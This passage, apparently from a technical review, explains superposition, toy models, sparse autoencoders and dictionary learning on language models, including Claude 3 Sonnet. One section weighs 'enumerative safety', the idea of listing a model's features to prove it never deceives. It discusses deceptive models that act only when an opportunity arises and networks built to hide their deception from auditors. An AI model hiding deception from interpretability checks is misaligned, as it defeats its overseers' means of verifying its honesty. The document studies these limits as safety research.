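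E × log(n / E)

For these numbers, that is a constant times about 265 dimensions. Beyond this point, doubling the width roughly halves the loss. If some features are more frequent than others, narrow models tend to drop the rare ones.

Elhage and colleagues were hopeful because the sharp transitions suggested that any model might have some regime with no superposition at all. In Guo's experiments, widening the model reduced the number of features it dropped, but the model still represented more features than it had dimensions at every width tested.

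### Neurons, and computing in superposition

Like the entries of the residual stream, the hidden numbers in these models are not neurons, because rotating all the directions together leaves the output unchanged. A layer has a privileged basis if something about its design makes certain directions special. Applying a ReLU to each hidden unit has this effect:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Elhage and colleagues trained this version with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 models at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. The neurons went from clean to mixed as the features became rarer:

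| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three have one feature each, and the other two share three |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features, with every neuron shared |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each as a different pair of neurons |

Clean and polysemantic neurons can therefore coexist in one layer, as they do in InceptionV1. However, the hidden ReLU was not useful for this task, and training tended to bypass it. If the hidden neurons had biases, for example, training made all the biases positive, which moved the neurons into the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

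The next task was to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require the hidden ReLU. Features could now be negative, and the obvious method uses two neurons for each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With this method, 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The researchers gave the model 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before. When the features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to only one feature. At 3%, a few neurons handled many of the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. The model still computed useful approximations, so models can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

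The researchers also traced how one such model limited interference. In a simplified version, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½. It then adds half its activation to the output for A and twice its activation to the output for B.

- If A is 1, the activation is 2. The output for A is correctly 1, but the output for B is falsely 4.
- If B is −1, the activation is ½. The output for B is correctly 1, and the output for A is only ¼ too high.

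Nearly all of the interference therefore affects B. Another neuron strongly lowers the output for B whenever A would raise it. This makes the total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

A neural network can compute far fewer features than it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered tasks such as reporting, for each pair of features in a list, whether both are active. While n neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with n, they can compute at most on the order of n² / log n. The proof relies on how much information the parameters can hold. A network design that has to work for any list of pairs must encode the list in its parameters, and a layer with n neurons has only about n² weights. For 10,000 neurons, the limit is roughly ten million features, ignoring constants. Adler and Shavit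 also constructed a network that comes close to the limit. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies only to designs that must handle every such list, and that a network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

It is less clear when ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a model that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply a ReLU to 100 features with only 50 neurons. The model beat the simple strategy of handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task contained an unintended mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a model on the corrected task with squared errors, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors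 to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the model spread each feature over five to seven neurons. The model in the absolute-value experiment did share neurons among features, even though it was trained with squared errors, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the task as well as on the loss.

### What a toy model can show about real ones

If language models use superposition in this way, their neurons do not correspond one-to-one with their features. The toy models may also explain why some SoLU neurons had one meaning when strongly active and others when weakly active. In the absolute-value models, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others, so nearly all of their strongest activations came from the main feature.

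The toy experiments showed that training produces superposition when features are sparse, outnumber the dimensions and differ in importance. The researchers built in these conditions and did not show that language models meet them, so the experiments cannot prove that real models work the same way. The activation function also matters, since the boundaries between regions looked quite different when Redwood Research repeated the experiments with other functions.

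The theory fits some observations. It predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and in InceptionV1 polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect rarer features. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. One likely function of that layer is to distinguish the uses of a single token, each of which is rare.

Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each represent one feature. Rotating the feature directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and there are still only two features. They also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons formed in networks with enough neurons for every feature, partly because of the random initial weights. Nobody has measured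 how much each cause contributes in a trained language model. The survey therefore uses a stricter definition, under which features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Applying that test to a real model requires knowing its features first.

The original toy models also had unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the model on limited data, with 10,000 very sparse features and two dimensions. On small datasets it memorized individual examples and arranged them as a regular polygon, while the feature directions had no clear pattern. With enough data it represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes, more data sometimes made the model worse on new inputs. If this carries over to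 language models, some of what they represent may be single memorized passages instead of general properties of text.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the features in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

The researchers easily removed superposition from the toy models by adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models, where many features are extremely rare and superposition may make a model effectively much bigger.

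Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than standard networks. A standard network computes every neuron for every token, so adding neurons increases the computation for each token. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks at a time, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. In 2026 Shi and colleagues reported that they had found no direct test of the prediction.

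The combined approach would reduce superposition during training just enough to make the features easier to find later. Elhage and colleagues thought a small reduction should barely increase the loss, because training settles at the amount of superposition that minimizes it, and the loss hardly changes near a minimum.

Finding the features after training does not change the model or its performance. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large amount of text and look for a set of directions that can be added together, only a few at a time, to produce each activation. This is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues imagined recording millions of neurons over billions of tokens, and looking for perhaps a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. They called this a major engineering challenge that AI companies' training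 systems were not designed for.

The toy model recovers features with the same matrix W that stored them, but researchers studying a real model have to discover the directions from the activations alone. Shi and colleagues stress that these are separate problems, and that a set of directions can rebuild the activations accurately without being the set the model uses. Researchers also have to decide how many directions to look for. If a model had one feature per neuron, they could count the neurons, but in a model with superposition they don't know the number in advance.

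## The proposal to check a model by listing all its features

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed using a complete list of a model's features to show that the model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. This was the main reason Elhage and colleagues wanted to resolve superposition. The team called the idea "enumerative safety". Nelson Elhage saw its potential, and Dario Amodei developed it further. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described it as a "north star" for the team's research at the time.

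### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The most important safety claims are universal. "This model will never lie to us" covers every input the model could receive, including inputs unlike anything in its training.
2. Tests cover only a sample of inputs, so they cannot establish a universal claim.
3. Features are the basic units of a network's computation, so a complete list of them would in a sense cover everything the network can do.
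4. Researchers could go through the list and show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist.

The third step replaces the set of all feature combinations, which is too large to check, with a list of individual features that someone might be able to check. If a model had 100 features that were each either on or off, they could combine in about 10³⁰ ways, but the list would have only 100 entries.

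Without superposition, researchers could list an MLP layer's features by listing its neurons. In the residual stream, they could find one feature's direction, remove it and look for the next in what was left. Superposition prevents both methods from working. Removing the direction of feature 1 from the toy model's pentagon leaves only one dimension. Features 2 and 3 then point one way along it and features 4 and 5 point the other way, so nobody can tell the members of each pair apart. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that could list all the features a "solution to superposition".

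Olah wrote that the proposal had "a significant chance of not working" and called it "vague" and "highly speculative". It would require solving superposition and then applying the solution to very large models. In a forum comment, Olah described the team's interpretability work as a "high-risk, high-reward bet" that might not succeed in time to matter.

In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a complete list would make it easy to show that a model has no feature for deceptive behavior, but they did not expect a capable model to lack one. A model has to represent deception to follow a story about a con artist, for example. They hoped instead to show that features for deception play no part in certain circuits. Olah suggested that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but thought it very unclear how to define them.

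### Samples of inputs

The first two steps are hard to dispute. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, testers can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three times in 10,000 on inputs of the same kind. Over a billion uses, that rate still allows up to 300,000 failures. A low failure rate in tests is good enough for many purposes, but not if the model misbehaves only in real use.

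But dictionary learning also relies on a sample of text, so the list can miss a feature that is active only in situations absent from that sample. This is more worrying because a deceptive model need not plan anything until an opportunity arises, a point by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger that Segerie (2023) quotes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Similarly, a factory cleaning robot needs no plan for what to do in a jungle. The weights that would produce the deceptive plan are already in the model, but its activations may not reveal them.

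Narrow samples are especially misleading. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he immediately saw interesting patterns. When he returned to the full range of training text, his explanation no longer held, because the same components often mainly did other things. He has since worried much more about explanations that hold only on narrow sets of inputs than about incomplete explanations of a whole model.

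### Whether a list of features can describe a model

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, challenged the third step. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis:

- Weak: networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions.
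- Strong: networks represent all, or the vast majority, of the features they use as directions.

Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak version. The proposal depends on the strong version, and on each direction having a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Finding more directions with clear meanings does little to show that the rest of the model works the same way.

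Elhage and colleagues had considered one way for the strong version to fail. A network could pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place of t gives x roughly, and the remaining digits give y. Elhage and colleagues thought models were unlikely to pack numbers this way widely. If one did, researchers could probably decode the packing like any other circuit, unless the model also did complex computations on the packed numbers.

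Smith argues that a list can also grow without improving anyone's understanding. Suppose a model represents colored shapes with three color features (red, blue and green) and three shape features (circle, triangle and square). A larger dictionary might list the nine combinations instead, from "red circle" to "green square". Each entry would be accurate, but the list would hide that the model represents color and shape separately. With ten properties that each have ten values, 100 features would become ten billion combinations. At the extreme, as Leo Gao of OpenAI had noted, a dictionary could have one entry for every example in the data.

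The shorter list also fails to show which features belong together. A picture of a red triangle and a blue square contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a blue triangle and a red square. This is known as the binding problem, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address it. In *Relational Composition*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn that a search for meaningful directions may miss such relations. For example, a model might attach the same ID vector to "red" and "triangle" to record that they belong together. A dictionary might then include the ID as a feature, although it means nothing in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. These relations matter for safety because knowing that features for "lie", "user" and "assistant" are active does not show who is lying to whom.

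Smith also doubts that a feature has one fixed meaning. In small Pythia language models, Smith found dictionary features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. In the examples from the whole dataset that activated them most, many of these features seemed to have a more specific role. Smith does not think this makes "noun number" the wrong description of their role in the relative-clause circuit. If Smith is right, researchers would have to interpret a feature separately in each circuit that uses it, even with a perfect dictionary. Olah drew a different lesson from his arithmetic study, where he suspected that superposition had hidden a simpler explanation.

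Smith's most important objection for safety is that a model may do things for which it has no feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. The program records its choice, but may have no part that represents the reasons. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. In the same way, a language model might pursue a goal through many separate habits without representing that goal. Smith uses chess only to show that knowledge can be tacit, and would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

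One could reply that the proposal covers circuits as well as features. The habits have to be somewhere in the weights, and someone who understood every circuit might be able to work out what the habits add up to. But no single circuit would contain the goal, so researchers could not rule out the goal by showing that a particular circuit was missing.

There is little direct evidence about the strong version. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a simple form of dictionary learning almost exactly recovered the known features used to make artificial data, but early attempts on a small language model were inconclusive. Smith argued that large enough dictionaries should converge on one set of features if the strong version were true, but knew of no evidence that they did.

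In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a reason not to treat a label as a full explanation, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that models compute mainly with directions. Smith considers that narrower claim more defensible but is still skeptical of it.

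### From a list to a missing circuit

Even with a complete list, researchers would still have to identify what is dangerous. Segerie compares features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the substance they form is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognize a gun. The properties that matter are high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, and these can have harmless parts. Situational awareness probably includes knowing the date and what the user needs, and a model without that knowledge would be less useful.

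A circuit shows how a model uses a feature, so Segerie seems too quick to conclude that stating the proposal in terms of circuits instead of features makes no real difference. If a model's features for deception helped it follow a novel but didn't influence how it reported its own work, that would be real evidence of honesty.

Checking circuits is a much larger job than checking features, though, and nobody knows how many features there would be. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active at once, and ask how many neurons a layer needs if a linear readout has to recover them. They prove that a number of the following order is enough:

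k² × log m

If k stays the same, doubling the number of neurons therefore roughly squares the number of features that this guarantees room for. Adler and Shavit's limit on computation is far lower, at about ten million features for 10,000 neurons. But even ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and many circuits involve more than two features. Researchers would also have to specify which circuits to rule out, which weakens the hope, expressed in the 2022 paper, that a list would help with dangers nobody had thought of.

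Someone could also design a network to hide what it does. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts cryptographic proofs that even a small deceptive AI could in principle make its deception impossible to find, but argues that training produces a special kind of system that is unlikely to be scrambled so thoroughly. If so, listing features could still work for trained models, even though it would fail for some possible networks.

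### Feature families and AI labeling

Olah's main hope for dealing with a very long list was that features fall into families. For example, a single description with one variable, the angle, covers all ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. The models in the study of Softmax Linear Units had neurons that each responded to a particular token in a particular language. Such a family with 1,000 tokens and 20 languages would have 20,000 members, but a reader would only need to understand the pattern.

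Families also partly solve the problem in Smith's example. The nine colored shapes form a family with two variables, and someone who noticed this could recover the six underlying features.

Olah also saw signs that researchers could find families by examining the weights. In image networks built with separate branches, similar neurons tended to appear in the same branch, and a small experiment suggested that networks without branches have a similar organization. The pattern did not hold in later layers, which Olah attributed to superposition. Most of his examples came from image models, so it was uncertain how far the findings would apply to language models. A family would support a guarantee only if all its members behaved alike, since a single exception could be dangerous.

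Labeling ten million features at one minute each would take one person about 80 years of full-time work, but AI could do much of it. Olah cited a proof of concept by Bills and colleagues for automating interpretability. He thought such methods might be necessary, though they would still require a solution to superposition.

He also worried about relying on one AI to audit another. Many ways around this problem would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods, and so less useful as an independent check. As a compromise, AI could speed up the work while people verify the important parts.

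### What would have to be true

For a list of features to support a claim such as "this model will never deceive us", four conditions would have to hold:

1. The list is complete. It includes every feature that can affect the model's behavior, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs, and researchers have a way to tell that nothing is missing. Anthropic's 2024 dictionary of 34 million features fell well short of this.
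2. The features are faithful. The model itself computes with them, so changing one changes the model's behavior as its label predicts. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model thinks in need not form a dictionary for its activations, so accurate reconstruction is not enough.
3. The interactions are readable. Researchers can follow how features combine, including which property belongs to which person or object, and their explanations hold on inputs they have not studied.
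4. Researchers can recognize a goal. They can distinguish a model that aims to deceive from one that merely represents deception, even if the aim consists of many small habits.

Showing that a model is dangerous is easier than showing it is safe, because an incomplete list may still contain one harmful circuit. The other three conditions would then have to hold only for that circuit. Smith, who is skeptical of exhaustive guarantees, thinks looking for features could be a good way to find examples of worrying behavior.

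## Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model, 2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed three approaches to finding a model's features. Anthropic's team tried all three, and in October 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported success with one of them in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained an ordinary one-layer language model, then used a second, simpler network to split the activations of the language model's 512 neurons into thousands of features.

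By then the team had given up on training models without superposition. Brian Chen had trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that four equally common features never occur together, and that each determines the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off:

- If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
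- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design would not make all its neurons monosemantic.

The remaining option was to apply dictionary learning to a trained model. The researchers were wary of the most powerful algorithms, which might recover features that the model cannot read from its own activations. They chose a sparse autoencoder, which is built much like an MLP layer and so should be about as good as one at separating features. It can also handle billions of examples.

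### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list f with one number for each dictionary feature, and tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first equation is the encoder, which decides how active each dictionary feature is. The second is the decoder. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results. The vectors b_e and b_d are biases. Training minimizes the average of:

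L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations, and the number λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations (4, 9, 8), and the dictionary contains the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). With both biases at zero, activations of 5 and 10 rebuild the list exactly:

5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3, 0) + (0, 6, 8) = (4, 9, 8)

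The penalty is 15λ. A dictionary with one direction per neuron could also rebuild the list, but it would need three active features, and the penalty would be 21λ.

The penalty also sets most activations to exactly zero. Suppose a single feature would give the best reconstruction at activation a. Training chooses the actual activation f to minimize (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, an activation of 5 becomes 4.5 and one of 0.3 becomes 0. A penalty on f² would instead give 2.5 and 0.15, so weak features would stay slightly active.

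The L1 penalty makes useful activations too small. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as a substitute for counting the active features, since a count gives training no gradient to follow. Later designs such as TopK avoid shrinking the activations. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

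Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every activation smaller and every direction longer. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, which lets the encoder correct for overlap between directions. In the example, the overlap means that measuring how far (4, 9, 8) points along each direction gives 8.6 and 11.8 instead of 5 and 10. An encoder can avoid this error by tilting its weights for each feature away from the other feature's direction, and Bricken and colleagues found that theirs did so for similar features.

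Some dictionary features stop activating on any input. Training then has no signal for adjusting them, so they stay dead and take up space. Four times during training, the researchers looked for features that had been inactive for the last 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an example that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly, and gave it small encoder weights so that it would be only weakly active at first. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary were dead at the end. Another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million and seemed to be artifacts of training. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis.

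Accurate reconstruction is not enough to judge an autoencoder by, but the team found no better measure it trusted, so it relied partly on reading the features and partly on toy models with known answers. An autoencoder's results can be very sensitive to its settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23% when it could use 50.

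### Arabic script, DNA and base64

The language model had one attention layer and one MLP layer, and the researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of public text. They then trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and mostly analyzed the dictionary with 4,096. They also trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting weights, and made dictionaries for it in the same way.

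The researchers began with a few features for kinds of text that a simple program could recognize. One was active on Arabic script, one on DNA sequences, and one on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and two symbols.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature is inactive on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active.

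Someone examining the neurons would probably have missed the Arabic feature. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and just one of those 20 was Arabic. The neuron that best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The researchers also tested the effect of changing the feature's value. When they set it to zero on Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. In a steering test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count. The autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on how the model uses them to choose a token, so these effects are good evidence that the feature plays a part in the model's own computation.

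The table compares four features with a program's estimate of whether the text is of the right kind, and with the closest feature in the second model:

| Feature | Correlation with the program | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the program also counts hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. The program also missed DNA sequences with spaces in them, which the DNA feature did detect.

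### Ratings of typical features

The researchers had chosen these features because they were easy to test, so they also needed to know how easy a typical feature was to interpret. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn scored several ranges of activation for each, 412 in all, on a scale up to 14. The score depended on how specific the interpretation was and how well it fitted the examples and the effect on the next token.

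The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron stood for. Other researchers challenged this result in 2026. Sampling the whole range of activations avoided the main weakness of the Softmax Linear Units study, which had used only the strongest ones. Weak activations still fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, so some features may point in slightly wrong directions.

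Claude rated many more features. It wrote an explanation of each from a set of examples, then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

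A control experiment showed that automated interpretability scores can mislead. The researchers shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The median feature from this scrambled model got a higher automated score for predicted activations than the median feature from the real one. Many of the scrambled model's features were active on just one token, such as "file", which made them easy to describe and predict. Among features active on more than one token, those from the real model scored higher. Jermyn also rated the real model's features higher, and predictions of the scrambled features' effects on the next token were no better than chance.

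In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found similar automated scores for trained and random models across a wide range of sizes. A feature with a high score is therefore easy to describe, but not necessarily something the model learned.

### How much of the layer the features explain

Bricken and colleagues measured what the dictionary missed by replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The resulting increase in loss was 21% of the increase from removing the layer entirely, so they say the dictionary recovers 79% of the layer's contribution. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovers 94.5%.

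These figures probably overstate how well the method works. A model that suddenly loses a whole layer does very badly, so almost any substitute looks good by comparison. In informal experiments, the researchers reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. They also expected each further gain to require more features than the last, because the features still missing would be rare.

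Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had independently reached similar conclusions a few weeks earlier. They worked outside Anthropic and built on experiments by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. They mainly studied the residual stream of two multi-layer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their dictionary features got higher automated scores than random directions or those from two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last.

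The researchers also tested sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model has to complete with a name mentioned earlier. Changing a few dictionary features moved the model's answer toward a different name, and this took fewer changes than one of the standard methods required.

The autoencoders' reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the model had become much less certain of the next token.

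Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic either, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and found that many of the features were interpretable. But more than half of all the features were very rarely active, and their encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction. Nanda could not work out what that direction meant.

### Whether two runs find the same features

If dictionary features reflect something real, separate runs should find the same ones. For each feature in the main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues looked for the most similar feature in a dictionary for their second model. The median correlation between the activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. They took this as a sign that the features were more than a product of the method. But the two models had the same design and training text, which made the test easier to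 pass.

Later work on larger models was less encouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In two runs on one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like Anthropic's, were more consistent than TopK ones, but the overlap fell as dictionaries grew.

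The features that reappear across training runs seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on predictions. The unstable ones were often active on fragments of words or punctuation. They differed from run to run but covered much the same region of activation space. Two runs can therefore share most of the important features and still produce different lists, which is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list to support a safety guarantee.

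### Feature splitting

The list of features also changes with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384, a pattern they call feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one is active mainly on letters and another on single digits. The digit feature helps predict the next token because the tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit cannot start with a digit. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it was active on base64 that encodes ordinary text. They had not been looking for this distinction and had not seen it in the smallest dictionary.

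Other splits are harder to interpret. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning favors "dataset" and "classifier". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, written for general readers, describes a feature for "God" that makes both "bless" and "-zilla" more likely, and suggests that with more features the religious uses would separate from Godzilla.

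Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would lie close together because they have similar effects, and a smaller dictionary would return one broad feature for each cluster. The size of the dictionary would then set the level of detail, and researchers could learn a lot without knowing the exact number of features.

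They also considered that there may be no correct number of features. Some features may vary continuously, as the angle of a curve does, so dividing them into any particular number of separate directions would be arbitrary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that splitting is unavoidable if a feature occupies several dimensions, the reconstruction has to be accurate, and the autoencoder is limited to using fewer features at a time than the feature has dimensions.

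The L1 penalty can also cause splitting by itself, because it favors combined entries like those in Smith's example of colored shapes. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate dictionary features would add 2 to the sum of activations, while a single feature for "the in physics", pointing diagonally between them, would reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss by giving the combination its own feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought many of the combinations were real. A model with a separate feature for "the" in physics can predict the next noun more precisely than one that adds up the effects of "the" and "physics".

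*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an even simpler case, with artificial activations drawn from two clusters. A large autoencoder with suitable random weights gets a lower loss than an ideal one with two features, even with unlimited data. A growing dictionary therefore doesn't prove that there are more real features to find.

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of true features on GPT-2, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others were finer versions or combinations of features it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.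 No dictionary size gave a complete list of basic units, because small dictionaries were incomplete and large ones contained compounds. They did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's later ones.

It may help to split a model's weights into components, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does, instead of looking for directions in its activations. In the language model tested, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many the method was allowed, while features in dictionaries trained on the activations kept splitting. This suggests that at least some splitting comes from dictionary training and not from the model.

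### "Engineering rather than science"

In October 2023, Olah judged that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. Anthropic took the same view when it announced the paper, describing the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science".

This optimism was based on the one-layer results, similar findings by Cunningham and colleagues in somewhat larger models, and Anthropic's own early experiments. More training data had also made the features sharper and easier to interpret, and AI companies have a lot of experience with training at larger scales.

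The engineering would still be hard. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large has a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the dictionary for that one layer has about 20 billion weights. Learning rare features might require much of the model's training text, and Bricken and colleagues thought the autoencoder could cost more to train than the model.

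Some of the problems that "Towards Monosemanticity" left open were scientific. The researchers had no reliable way to recognize a good feature, and did not know whether a correct number of features existed. They also did not know whether attention layers had superposition of their own, or how to get from millions of features to an understanding of the whole model. Their largest dictionary had 256 features for every neuron, and they were still finding new and rarer ones.

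Olah's judgment was reasonable if the aim was to extract many readable features from a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet the following May in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). His judgment was much less secure as a claim about listing every feature, because the team could not yet say what a complete list would be, even for a model with 512 neurons.

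## Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and those still missing

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model in the spring of 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on it to test whether dictionary learning works on large models. They extracted millions of features, many of them easy to interpret. They also tested how complete the collection was and concluded that it probably lacked most of the model's features.

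### Training the dictionaries

The researchers trained their sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features, and they suspected that models spread many features over several layers. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so it combines the parts of a feature that those layers contribute, but not any parts that later layers add.

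The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers can therefore train a large dictionary for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. To choose between them, the researchers trained many autoencoders and noted which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. As compute increased, the loss fell along a smooth curve, and the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends, called scaling laws, to decide how long to train their largest dictionary. As in the one-layer study, the loss was only a proxy for how interpretable the features were.

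They trained three dictionaries:

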